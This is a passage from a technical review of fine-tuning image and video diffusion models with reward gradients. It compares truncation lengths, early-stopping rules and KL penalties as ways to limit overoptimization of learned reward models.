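With $a = 1.1$, this total is 1 for K = 1, 15.9 for K = 10 and 1,164 for K = 50. The first ten steps of the 50-step chain account for 62% of the total, so the update comes mostly from steps where the image was still nearly pure noise.

The huge gradient is correct in this linear example, but in a real network the gradient is accurate only over a tiny distance. Raising $\theta$ by 0.01 moves $x_0$ by 11.6. A network is far from linear over such a distance, so the slope at the starting point poorly predicts the reward at the end.

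The gradients also become very uneven across images. In a real sampler, $a$ is a matrix of derivatives that differs from image to image. Suppose it acts like 1.05 for one image in a batch and 1.15 for another. At K = 50, their gradients are 209 and 7,218, so the second image determines almost the whole update. At K = 5, they are 5.5 and 6.7. If $a$ is below 1, truncation loses much less of the gradient. For $a = 0.9$, the sum over 50 steps is 9.9, and the last ten steps contribute 6.5 of it.

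DRTune stops the gradient at the network's input, which keeps the sum small whatever $a$ is. The step can be written as $x_t + [(a-1)x_t + \theta]$, where the bracket is the network's output. Stopping the gradient removes $(a-1)x_t$ from the derivative, so each selected step contributes exactly 1. This makes the gradient less accurate, because when $a = 1.1$ the first step actually has 107 times as much influence as the last.

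Clark and colleagues measured this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that the length of the gradient exploded as K increased. While training on PickScore, they then tried thresholds from 0.001 to 1,000 for gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than the threshold. For K = 50, the smallest threshold improved training substantially and the largest impeded it, but for K = 1 the threshold made almost no difference.

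The optimizer probably explains part of this. Clark and colleagues used AdamW, which divides each weight's update by a running average of that weight's recent gradient size. Consistently large gradients therefore do no harm, but a single enormous one inflates the average and can shrink the updates for hundreds of steps. Clipping prevents that, but it does not change a gradient's direction, and it did not fully close the gap between K = 50 and K = 1.

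The gradient's direction changes a great deal with K, and beyond K = 30 it was nearly at right angles to the gradient for K = 1. We would expect this if the early steps' contributions were much larger than the last step's and unrelated to it. The angle doesn't show which direction is better, because with so many trainable weights even random noise would be nearly at right angles to a useful gradient.

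### The two ablations of 2023

Both founding papers trained models with different truncation lengths on HPSv2. The table puts AlignProp's scores on DRaFT's scale by dividing them by ten.

| Steps that carry the gradient | DRaFT: HPSv2 | DRaFT: gain | AlignProp: HPSv2 | AlignProp: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.2695 | – | 0.274 | – |
| K = 50 | 0.3033 | 0.0338 | – | – |
| K = 30 | 0.3116 | 0.0421 | – | – |
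| K = 10 | 0.3431 | 0.0736 | 0.314 | 0.040 |
| K = 5 | 0.3500 | 0.0805 | – | – |
| K = 1 | 0.3467 | 0.0772 | 0.291 | 0.017 |
| K = 1 with repeats (DRaFT-LV) | 0.3536 | 0.0841 | – | – |
| Random K from 0 to 50 | – | – | 0.330 | 0.056 |

The DRaFT experiments varied K, the number of final sampling steps that the gradient passes through. After the same 10,000 updates, models with K of 10 or less had gained about twice as much reward as the one with K = 50. Performance on the aesthetic score also got worse as K rose above 10. A smaller K reduces the compute per update as well. With K = 1, an update needs 50 forward passes through the network and one backward pass. With K = 50 and checkpointing, it needs about 100 forward passes and 50 backward passes, which is roughly four times as much compute if a backward pass takes twice as much as a forward pass.

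In the AlignProp experiments, K = 1 did worst. It gained less than half as much as K = 10 and under a third as much as random K.

The papers agree that full backpropagation works badly, but they describe different failures. In the DRaFT paper, it learned slowly, and after 10,000 updates its reward was still the lowest of all the DRaFT models in the table. Prabhudesai and colleagues' model collapsed to a single image within two epochs, which they attribute to overoptimization. That is possible, because always producing the highest-scoring image would maximize the reward if it was the aesthetic score. But a few badly directed updates can also damage a generator so much that it ignores its prompt, and the reward need not be high in that case. Prabhudesai and colleagues do not report the collapsed model's reward, which would have distinguished the two explanations. Instability seems at least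 as likely, given how quickly the model collapsed and the exploding gradients that Clark and colleagues measured.

Differences in the training settings could explain some of this. Clark and colleagues clipped gradients in all their experiments, while the AlignProp paper gives no clipping threshold. AlignProp's learning rate was 0.001, five times the rate in DRaFT's HPSv2 runs. Adam largely removes the gradient's length from the update, so the learning rate determines how far each update moves the weights. An update in a bad direction would therefore have done several times as much damage in AlignProp. This could explain why full backpropagation collapsed in AlignProp but only learned slowly in DRaFT. It cannot explain why K = 1 did so badly in AlignProp, because a higher learning rate should have made that run learn faster.

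Training length might explain that instead. DRaFT's 10,000 updates used 16 images each. AlignProp's models trained for 100 epochs, but Prabhudesai and colleagues do not say how many updates an epoch contained. If there were few, the score of 0.291 may come from a model that had barely started learning. Even so, K = 1 ended slightly ahead in DRaFT's result, so the curves for K = 1 and K = 10 would have to cross later in training to match it.

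Numerical precision is a less obvious possible explanation for the different results. At the last step, the network's prediction enters the image multiplied by a small factor, $\sigma_1/\alpha_1$, so the gradient for K = 1 starts out small. Prabhudesai and colleagues kept the frozen weights in float16, which rounds very small values to zero. Clark and colleagues used bfloat16, which can represent far smaller values. Rounding gradients to zero would hurt K = 1 more than longer truncation lengths. This explanation is speculative, and nobody seems to have tried to reproduce one paper's result with the other's settings.

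A more basic problem is that both ablations report only the proxy reward, and when the concern is overoptimization, it's not clear that a higher reward is better. Clark and colleagues write that the DRaFT-1 models for HPSv2 and PickScore, which produced DRaFT's best scores, were overfit to the reward, with less diversity and photorealism. AlignProp's model with K = 1 may have had the lowest reward because it had changed the least, in which case it may also have degraded the least.

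Prabhudesai and colleagues say that random K gave the best results in their human evaluation, but their paper reports human comparisons only with Stable Diffusion, ReFL and DDPO, not between values of K. Their claims about short gradients are also hard to reconcile. They say that backpropagating through only a few steps underfits the reward, but also that ReFL, which backpropagates through one network call, overoptimized after only 14 updates. Both could be true if ReFL spoils its images without gaining much reward. However, the evidence that ReFL overoptimized is a set of sample pictures, and ReFL also differs from AlignProp in that it never scores a finished image.

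Truncation is therefore an unreliable way to slow training. In Clark and colleagues' experiments, it made the reward rise faster, so any damage that accompanies a given reward would have come sooner. Backpropagating through only the last step (K = 1) did not lower the reward there, but in AlignProp it lost about 70% of the reward gain.

### Is the change confined to texture?

A common objection to short truncation is that it can alter only surface detail. The sampler settles an image's content and layout in its early steps and fills in texture in the late ones. Prabhudesai and colleagues confirmed this for AlignProp by switching off the trained LoRA weights for ten steps at a time. The weights mainly affected content in the early steps and fine detail in the late ones. A gradient limited to the last step therefore seems able to change only texture. If so, truncation would help slow overoptimization,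 since the model could learn to produce garish colours but could hardly lose its ability to follow the prompt.

The argument would hold if each step had its own weights, but in DRaFT all 50 steps share one set of LoRA weights, and the step number enters the network only as an input. An update that improves the last step therefore changes the others as well. Clark and colleagues tested this by sampling with the base model first and switching on the trained weights for only the last M steps. The images changed substantially only when the trained weights were on for at least the last 10 to 20 steps, even though the gradient had covered only the end of the chain. They also ran the reverse test, with the trained weights on for only the first M steps, and found that the early steps mattered too.

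Training on the last step can also improve an image's content. When prompted for a raccoon washing dishes, the base model showed one in fewer than half of its attempts. After DRaFT-LV training on a mixture of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score, it almost always did.

Wang and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence from FLUX.1-dev, which has 12 billion parameters. They trained it on HPSv2.1 for 300 updates with each of several methods, then ran GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether images contain the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The base model scored 63.25. DRaFT-LV raised this to 68.31, compared with 65.94 for ReFL, 66.78 for DRTune and 67.44 for a two-step method called LeapAlign.

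DRaFT-LV also had the highest score of any method for placing two requested objects in one image (86.36, up from 76.52) and for counting (75.00, up from 70.31). Methods whose gradients reach earlier sampling steps did better at giving each object its own colour, where the best scored 60.00 against DRaFT-LV's 50.00, and at spatial position, where the best scored 27.25 against 23.25. Reaching earlier steps may therefore help with some kinds of composition, but last-step training can improve more than texture.

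Because updates from the last steps also change the early ones, short truncation is more useful as a training method but less useful for slowing overoptimization. When K = 1, the early steps change only as a side effect of updating the last step, and no gradient passes through them to correct a harmful change. The next update then improves the last step for whatever $x_1$ the altered early steps produce. In principle, a truncated method could therefore lose more content per point of reward than a stable full gradient would, if one could be computed.

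### Reaching the early steps without a long chain

In much of the later work, researchers accept that long chains are unstable but still try to give the early steps a gradient. In an early attempt, Clark and colleagues trained a critic, a second network that predicts the final reward from a half-finished image, and followed its gradient instead of backpropagating through the remaining steps. This beat full backpropagation but not the truncated versions, and the critic's predictions were poor for very noisy images.

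LeapAlign (2026) replaces the long chain with two leaps. It runs the sampler without gradients and stores every state, then picks two steps, $k$ and $j$, and travels from $x_k$ to $x_j$ and from $x_j$ to $x_0$ using one predicted velocity for each leap. The leaps land slightly off target, at $\hat{x}_0$ rather than $x_0$, so the method corrects the value without touching the gradient:

$$x_0 \leftarrow \hat{x}_0 + \text{sg}(x_0 - \hat{x}_0)$$

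The right-hand side equals the real image, so the reward model scores the image the sampler actually made, while the gradient flows through the leaps. The product contains at most one matrix of derivatives, which LeapAlign also scales down. Wang and colleagues observed that the training reward could collapse when the correction grew very large. This is a failure of optimization rather than overoptimization, because the proxy reward itself falls.

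Their own framework, FlowBP, offers three alternatives. FlowBP-Sparse replays the sampler from stored velocities and recomputes only a few of them with gradients. The result is a plain sum like DRTune's, but FlowBP-Sparse scores the finished image. FlowBP-Bridge adds one matrix of derivatives between an earlier and a later part of the chain. FlowBP-Lagrange makes LeapAlign's leaps more accurate by combining several velocities in each.

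In tests of FlowBP-Bridge, the reward was highest with moderate coupling between the two parts and fell when the coupling was strong. This fits DRaFT's result for chaining, where K = 5 did slightly better than K = 1 and K = 30 did much worse.

FlowBP-Sparse was designed to avoid truncation and can in principle train any sampling step, but its settings mean it mostly trains late steps, as truncated methods do. On FLUX.1-dev, it activates three of 25 steps per image, with each step's probability proportional to the fourth power of its position in the chain. By that formula, about 92% of the active steps fall among the last ten.

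Which image the reward model scores seems to matter independently of which steps are trained. ReFL and DRTune score a one-call estimate of the image, which is blurrier than the generator's finished image. When Wang and colleagues made both methods score the finished image instead, the optimized reward and all four held-out scores rose. ReFL's PickScore, for example, went from 23.69 to 23.81. The gains are small but consistent, and unlike most of the differences in this area, they come from changing only one thing.

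*SHORTFT* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2025) shortens the sampling chain itself. During fine-tuning, it replaces long stretches of the chain with a four-step version of Hyper-SD, a fast generator trained to follow the same path from noise to image as Stable Diffusion 1.5. The gradient can then reach the early steps from the image through a handful of network calls. The shortcut's images are closer to the original model's than an image predicted in a single network call. Because some fine detail still differs, training gradually restores the original steps over four stages, and the finished model samples without shortcuts.

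ShortFT also gives different parts of the chain their own LoRA weights, on the grounds that the early steps rely on the prompt and the late ones on what is already visible in the image. With separate weights, what the last step learns no longer carries over to the early steps, so the early steps need to receive gradients directly. Guo and colleagues argue that DRaFT-K and ReFL fit the prompt less well because they neglect the early steps. DRaFT-LV's GenEval scores suggest that this isn't generally true of models that share their weights across steps.

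These methods are all designed to increase reward, improve fit to the prompt or stabilize training, not to delay overoptimization. Backpropagating into the sampling steps that determine content might well make overoptimization happen sooner.

### What happens to quality

*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) is more informative than the 2023 ablations because it varies K and reports a score other than the optimized reward. It fine-tunes Wan2.1, a 1.3-billion-parameter text-to-video model. The reward comes from a frozen vision-language model that answers questions about each video, such as whether it matches the prompt and whether the motion is physically plausible. The reported score is the overall result on VBench-2.0, a separate benchmark with 1,013 prompts.

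| K (of 25 steps) | VBench-2.0 | Gain over base model | Memory per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.99 | – | – |
| 1 | 53.16 | 0.17 | 56 GB |
| 2 | 54.36 | 1.37 | 63 GB |
| 3 | 55.05 | 2.06 | 69 GB |
| 4 | 55.38 | 2.39 | 75 GB |

Three runs of the default setting, K = 4, had a standard deviation of 0.26. The gain for K = 1 is therefore indistinguishable from noise, and the gain from K = 3 to K = 4 is nearly so. The improvements between K = 1 and K = 3 are real. This favours AlignProp's view that K = 1 is too short, but the experiment could not test long chains because 80 GB of GPU memory limited it to K = 4.

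*Diffusion-DRF* compares the best checkpoint of each model, so a model that declined early isn't penalized for training too long. This suggests that backpropagating through more steps got more real improvement out of the reward before quality declined. The comparison doesn't show why K = 1 peaked so low. It may have started to overoptimize almost at once, or it may have learned too slowly to improve much.

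Truncation did not prevent the decline in any of these experiments. With K = 4, training still collapsed after about 3,000 updates. When the reward was VideoAlign, a learned model that scores whole videos, and the gradient again covered only the last K steps, quality peaked at update 500, compared with 1,500 for the question-based reward. Training on PickScore did worse still, lowering the overall score to 49.62, below the base model's, and VBench-2.0's diversity score from 58.6 to 29.5. In these experiments, the choice of reward affected the timing of the decline far more than the choice of K has been shown to.

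In the image experiments, too, Clark and colleagues and Jena and colleagues observed losses of diversity even with K = 1, so short truncation does not reliably prevent overoptimization.

A failed experiment by Clark and colleagues may help explain why K matters less than one might hope. They tried to save compute in DRaFT-LV by calculating the reward's gradient with respect to the pixels once and reusing it for the re-noised copies, but training became unstable and the model did not learn. They suggest that the gradient may differ too much between the original image and its copies, even though these look almost the same. If that is right, the reward model's gradient changes sharply between nearly identical images, and backpropagating through a single sampling step is enough to exploit small, accidental variations in its score. Standard DRaFT-LV averages the gradient over several copies, which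 might reduce the effect of these variations, but Clark and colleagues compared it with DRaFT-1 only on reward.

Telling slower overoptimization from slower training requires plotting quality against proxy reward for different truncation lengths, and none of these studies does so. A few of the final scores in Wang and colleagues' experiments are close enough together to allow a rough comparison. ReFL trains one network call within the last 11 of 25 steps, DRaFT-LV trains the last step, and DRTune trains three scattered steps plus its final jump. The two right-hand columns show ratings of prompt fit and image quality by UnifiedReward, a vision-language reward model.

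| Generator | Method | HPSv2.1 (optimized) | PickScore | ImageReward | Fit to prompt | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | ReFL | 0.3872 | 23.40 | 1.380 | 3.478 | 3.946 |
| SD3.5-M | DRTune | 0.3870 | 23.29 | 1.379 | 3.456 | 3.887 |
| FLUX.1-dev | ReFL | 0.3930 | 23.69 | 1.392 | 3.501 | 4.029 |
| FLUX.1-dev | DRTune | 0.3920 | 23.67 | 1.427 | 3.540 | 4.070 |
| FLUX.1-dev | DRaFT-LV | 0.3900 | 23.63 | 1.391 | 3.526 | 4.026 |

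At equal reward, no method has a consistent advantage. On SD3.5-M, ReFL equals or beats DRTune on every held-out score. On FLUX.1-dev, DRTune leads on three of the four, and DRaFT-LV, whose gradients reach back the least far into sampling, is close to ReFL on all of them. But each result comes from a single run, stopped after 250 or 300 updates while every score was still above the base model's, and Wang and colleagues did not measure diversity. Differences between the methods might appear with longer training, once overoptimization sets in.

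Clark and colleagues had better material for this test in 2023. After 10,000 updates, well past the point where images begin to deteriorate, their models with K = 10 and K = 1 and their ReFL model had HPSv2 scores of 0.3431, 0.3467 and 0.3427. They could have answered the question fairly directly by scoring those three sets of images with PickScore and measuring the LPIPS distance between images for the same prompt.

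## What does early stopping achieve?

Early stopping means saving copies of the weights (checkpoints) during training and using an earlier copy instead of the last one. This can avoid the decline in quality, but it cannot produce a better model than the best one on the path the optimizer took. Clark and colleagues tried early stopping on DRaFT and, judging by held-out PickScore, found it less effective than scaling down the trained LoRA weights.

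### How wide the window is

The best-known measurements of such a path come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, then tracked the whole rise and fall of the gold score as they optimized against a proxy. Doing this with human raters would have been very expensive.

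One of their two optimizers was best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. Measured from the base model's level, the gold score followed

$$\text{quality} = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it then predicted the scores up to $n$ = 60,000.

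Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Quality peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$ and is back at the base model's level when $d = 10$. It stays within 10% of the peak as long as $0.1(d-5)^2 \le 0.25$, which gives a window 3.16 wide. An optimizer that moves 0.5 per step crosses this window in about 6 steps, while one that is 200 times slower takes about 1,265. (The numbers only illustrate the shape. Real best-of-n sampling would need some 200 billion responses per prompt to reach $d = 5$.)

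If both optimizers follow this curve, early stopping recovers the same peak for both. The fast one needs a checkpoint at least every six steps, but both need the same number of checkpoints per unit of distance, so scoring them takes the same total compute. Storage is rarely a problem with LoRA, since AlignProp's 800,000 trained parameters take about 3 MB. One can save a checkpoint at every step, score a few widely spaced ones after the run, and then score more around the best one. The speed of reward gradients is therefore only a minor obstacle to good stopping, and it matters much more whether the fast optimizer follows a worse curve.

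### Whether optimizers share a curve

Gao and colleagues' other optimizer, PPO, followed a different formula, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. It moved much further from the base model than best-of-n for the same improvement or decline. They therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different optimizers have optimized. A change unrelated to the reward can increase the divergence without affecting either score, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour greatly. Reward gradients are well targeted by design, so a small divergence is only weak evidence that a DRaFT model has avoided overoptimization.

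The two optimizers looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, but PPO's gold score peaked higher. PPO would therefore still have scored higher if each optimizer had been stopped at its peak.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the PPO formula also fits language models trained on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Image generators trained with reward gradients may follow a differently shaped curve. They can also lose diversity, which a gold score for single responses does not measure.

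Models stopped at nearly the same reward can still differ clearly in diversity. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with several sampling-based methods and compared checkpoints that scored about 0.95 on GenEval. DreamSim diversity was 0.302 in the base model. It fell to 0.155 with Flow-GRPO, to 0.095 with Advantage Weighted Matching, and to between 0.163 and 0.184 with RAM, depending on its KL penalty. The methods differ in regularization, and most of the results come from a single checkpoint, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

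Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty worked much like early stopping. They trained language models using PPO with penalties of different strengths. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off sooner. It also allowed a higher proxy score at a given distance from the base model, but did not change the gold score at that distance. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

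### What a smaller learning rate changes

In the worked example, dividing the learning rate by 200 would widen the fast optimizer's window from 6 steps to 1,265 without raising the peak, and training would take 200 times as much compute. Saving checkpoints more often achieves the same result with far less compute.

A learning rate that falls during training makes more sense, because it makes the updates smaller when overoptimization is most likely. In their longer runs, Clark and colleagues multiplied the rate by $\min(10/\sqrt{\text{step}},\,1)$, which keeps it constant for 100 updates and reduces it to a tenth by update 10,000. If each update moves the model a distance proportional to the learning rate, those 10,000 updates move it as far as 1,900 at the full rate. Checkpoints saved at regular intervals also differ less from one another towards the end. Clark and colleagues say that the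 decay slightly improved their results but was not critical.

Large updates can also change the path by overshooting or amplifying noise. In *ReDiF*, Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025) used PPO to train a generator with few sampling steps to imitate one with many. When they trained all the weights, one of two runs lost most of its diversity. Making PPO's clip range ten times narrower, which limits each update more, restored the diversity and improved the average FID from 29.8 to 22.2. However, they compared only the last checkpoints, so the narrower range may have led to a better path, or it may just have kept the model nearer to its starting point, which stopping earlier would also have done.

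### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule that provably stops training before true reward declines. The rule is derived for an agent with finitely many states and actions, whose behaviour can be written as a vector $\eta$ that lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A reward function is a vector $R$ with one entry for each state-action pair, and the expected reward is the dot product $\eta \cdot R$.

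The rule requires an upper bound $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy reward $R_1$ and the true reward. Training stops at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which the next step would gain too little proxy reward per unit of distance:

$$\frac{\eta_{i+1}\cdot R_1 - \eta_i\cdot R_1}{\|\eta_{i+1} - \eta_i\|} < \sin(\theta)\,\|R_1\|$$

Here $\|R_1\|$ counts only the directions in which behaviour can vary. To see why this works, let $\varphi$ be the angle between the direction of travel and $R_1$, so that the left-hand side is $\|R_1\|\cos\varphi$. In the worst case, the true reward points a further $\theta$ away from the direction of travel. The true reward then starts to fall once $\varphi + \theta$ exceeds 90°, which is equivalent to $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. With $\theta$ = 30°, training stops when the gain per unit of distance drops below half its maximum.

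If the gain per unit of distance only decreases during training, the rule also picks the policy with the best worst-case true reward on the path. If that assumption fails, the rule still prevents a decline but may stop at a worse point. Underestimating $\theta$ is more serious, because the true reward may then fall as far as it would without the rule.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated environments such as grid worlds. Without it, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every such decline, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Most runs would not have declined, so stopping them early brought no benefit. The loss was smaller when $\theta$ was small.

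In principle the argument extends to an image generator, with one entry in the vector for every possible image. But nobody can measure distances in a space that large, and $\theta$ would have to cover all the strange images the reward model has never been tested on. If $\theta$ were close to 90°, training would have to stop almost immediately. The guarantee also applies only to a true reward that scores images one at a time, so it doesn't protect against diversity collapse.

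### What can signal the stopping point

The training reward is no use for deciding when to stop. Tighkhorshid and colleagues found that it stayed high or kept rising after their images had stopped improving, so they used held-out FID to decide how long to train. FID suits their purpose better than it suits preference tuning, because their generator is supposed to reproduce another model's images. Testing on new prompts doesn't solve the problem either if the same reward model scores the images, since AlignProp's score also rose on unseen animals.

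A held-out reward model is better, but the choice of model can decide the answer. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, a generator trained only to raise its CLIP score, a measure of fit to the prompt, changed as follows relative to the base model:

| Training step | CLIP (optimized) | ICT | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | +0.26% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
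| 300 | +6.56% | +4.45% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | +6.16% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

Anyone monitoring HPS or HP, which measure human preference, would have stopped at about step 200, with nearly half of the CLIP gain and almost no loss. ICT, which the paper groups with CLIP as a measure of fit to the prompt, was still rising at step 400. ICT and HP each predicted human choices correctly about 88% of the time, so poor accuracy does not explain the disagreement. The best model to monitor is probably one that measures something the training reward leaves out.

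Held-out measures don't always rise to a peak at which training could stop. When Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro on HPSv2, PickScore and two other held-out measures showed no consistent upward trend. They then built a detector for structural faults by using about 200 example images to refine the instructions given to a vision-language model. The detector reached 80% accuracy on their pairs of clean and faulty images, more than any existing reward model they tested, so it might be a better signal for when to stop.

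Early stopping needs a separate limit on diversity loss, because held-out reward models do not measure it. Diversity may fall from the first update, as it did in the GRPO experiments of Liu and colleagues. In that case no checkpoint is best on both held-out reward and diversity, and someone has to decide beforehand how much diversity to give up.

Drift from the base model is easy to track, and the best amount of drift at which to stop may be similar across generators. With the same reward model and optimizer, Gao and colleagues' language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the base model. The best number of training steps is less consistent across setups. Tighkhorshid and colleagues saw overoptimization begin later on 64-pixel images than on 512-pixel ones, and in *Diffusion-DRF* the best checkpoint came much earlier with one reward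 than with another.

Human raters can check the final candidates but are poorly suited to finding the checkpoint where quality peaks. With 500 comparisons, the standard error of a preference rate near 50% is 2.2 percentage points, and neighbouring checkpoints near the peak usually differ by less than raters could detect. Because these differences are so small, stopping slightly too early or too late does little harm. The selected checkpoint should be evaluated with a different score from the one used to select it, since luck will slightly inflate its selection score.

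*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport* automates the visual check. A vision-language model compares new images with a description of mild collapse for each reward. When it detects a match, the system drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. The paper argues for acting early because training is hard to rescue once the signs of collapse are obvious.

### Stopping leaves the reward as it was

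The same paper argues that early stopping halts training before collapse but doesn't address the causes of reward hacking. It attributes reward hacking to methods that pursue one global reward target even though prompts differ in how much reward they allow. The target cannot be the cause in the loss the paper gives, because it is a constant there and doesn't affect the gradient. But differences between prompts do limit what a single stopping point can achieve.

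Suppose quality follows $d(0.6 - 0.1d)$ for half of the prompts and $d(1.4 - 0.1d)$ for the other half. The average is $d(1 - 0.1d)$, the curve from the earlier example, so the best single checkpoint is again at $d = 5$, with an average quality of 2.5. By then, the first half has fallen from its peak of 0.9 to 0.5, while the second half is still improving. Stopping each half at its own peak would give an average of 2.9. One could do this by keeping two checkpoints and choosing between them by prompt, but only with a way to tell which half a prompt belongs to.

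A better reward model changes the curve itself. Gao and colleagues found that $\beta$ fell smoothly with larger proxy reward models. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with height $\alpha^2/4\beta$. If $\alpha$ stays the same, halving $\beta$ doubles both the peak's height and the $d$ at which it occurs.

Developers can also stop, collect judgements of the new images, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit for PPO by assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in each round and that the distances add up. Each of $k$ rounds then covers a distance $d/k$, and the total is

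$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d\log k$$

so splitting the same distance into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final quality. They expect this to break down when the rounds become very short.

Early stopping may be necessary even with a better reward. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that training on several rewards at once delayed reward hacking and made it less severe. However, reward hacking could still take over with enough training, and the paper recommends early stopping as a safeguard.

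## What does a KL penalty buy, and what does it cost?

A KL penalty lowers the training objective as the model moves away from the base model. This changes where training converges, whereas early stopping only picks a point along the optimizer's path. The best model under a penalty still produces a range of images, so in principle training can run to convergence without collapsing. The drawbacks are that the model gains less reward or gains it more slowly, and someone has to choose the penalty's strength. The penalty also discourages good changes as much as bad ones.

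With penalty weight $\lambda$, the objective for prompt $c$ is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim p_\theta}\left[r(x_0,c)\right] - \lambda\,\text{KL}\left(p_\theta(x_0|c)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(x_0|c)\right)$$

where the KL divergence is the average of $\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{base}})$ over the fine-tuned model's images.

### From final images to sampling paths

Nobody can compute this divergence directly, because the probability density of an image is an integral over every sequence of noisy arrays that could have led to it. The density of a whole sampling path, from $x_T$ to $x_0$, is much easier to compute because, with a stochastic sampler, it is a product of Gaussian densities, one per step.

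The KL divergence between two models' paths equals the divergence between their final images plus a term for how differently they reach the same image:

$$\text{KL}_{\text{path}} = \text{KL}_{\text{image}} + \mathbb{E}_{x_0}\left[\text{KL}\left(p_\theta(x_{1:T}|x_0,c)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(x_{1:T}|x_0,c)\right)\right]$$

The last term cannot be negative, so the path KL is an upper bound on the KL between images. It is also a sum over steps, because both models start from the same noise distribution:

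$$\text{KL}_{\text{path}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}\left(p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\right)\right]$$

The sampling-based method in *DPOK* (2023) uses this bound as its penalty.

Each term has a simple form. At step $t$, both models draw $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian with the same standard deviation $s_t$, so the KL between the two draws is the squared distance between their means divided by $2s_t^2$. Each mean depends linearly on the predicted noise. If $b_t$ is the coefficient that the sampler gives to that prediction, then

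$$\text{KL}_{\text{path}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{b_t^2}{2s_t^2}\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t,c,t)\right\|^2\right]$$

Computing the penalty requires running the fine-tuned and base networks on the same noisy array and comparing their outputs. This adds one network call per penalized step. If the fine-tuning uses LoRA, it doesn't require a second copy of the weights, since switching off the adapter gives back the base model.

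The formula breaks down for a deterministic sampler, because the weight $b_t^2/2s_t^2$ goes to infinity as $s_t$ goes to zero. If the base model turns starting noise $x_T$ into the "image" $x_T$, and the fine-tuned model turns it into $x_T + 0.1$, the two distributions of images are almost the same, with a KL of 0.005. But the path KL is infinite, because the two models never produce the same image from the same starting noise.

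In practice, researchers drop the weights. Jena and colleagues penalize the plain sum of $\|\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon_{\text{base}}\|^2$, and they use DDIM for Stable Diffusion 1.4. This sum is a reasonable penalty for changing the network, but with a deterministic sampler it no longer bounds a KL divergence between the samplers' paths, and values of $\lambda$ aren't comparable across samplers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, also generate images deterministically, but then add fresh noise to the finished images and compare the two networks' velocities on the noised images.

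Truncation also affects the penalty. Jena and colleagues backpropagate both the penalty and the reward through only the last K steps, with K = 1 in their experiments. The penalty then directly constrains only the last noise prediction, and no term corrects the earlier steps if they drift.

### The distribution that the penalty aims for

Suppose the generator can represent any distribution $q$. Define the tilted distribution

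$$p^*(x|c) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x|c)\,e^{r(x,c)/\lambda}}{Z(c)}, \qquad Z(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{base}}}\left[e^{r(x,c)/\lambda}\right]$$

where $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r = \lambda\log(p^*/p_{\text{base}}) + \lambda\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \lambda\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}) = \lambda\log Z(c) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$$

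Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is smallest when $q = p^*$. The tilted distribution $p^*$ is therefore the unique optimum, whereas a point mass is optimal without a penalty.

If the base model produces two images equally often and one scores a point higher, the tilted model produces the higher-scoring image $e^{1/\lambda}$ times as often, which is 2.7 times for $\lambda = 1$ and 22,000 times for $\lambda = 0.1$. The right $\lambda$ therefore depends on the reward's units. HPSv2 scores for good and mediocre images may differ by only 0.05, which would hardly affect the odds at $\lambda = 1$.

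As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the tilted distribution also collapses, but onto the highest-reward image that the base model can produce. *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with training without a penalty, which may settle on something the base model would never produce.

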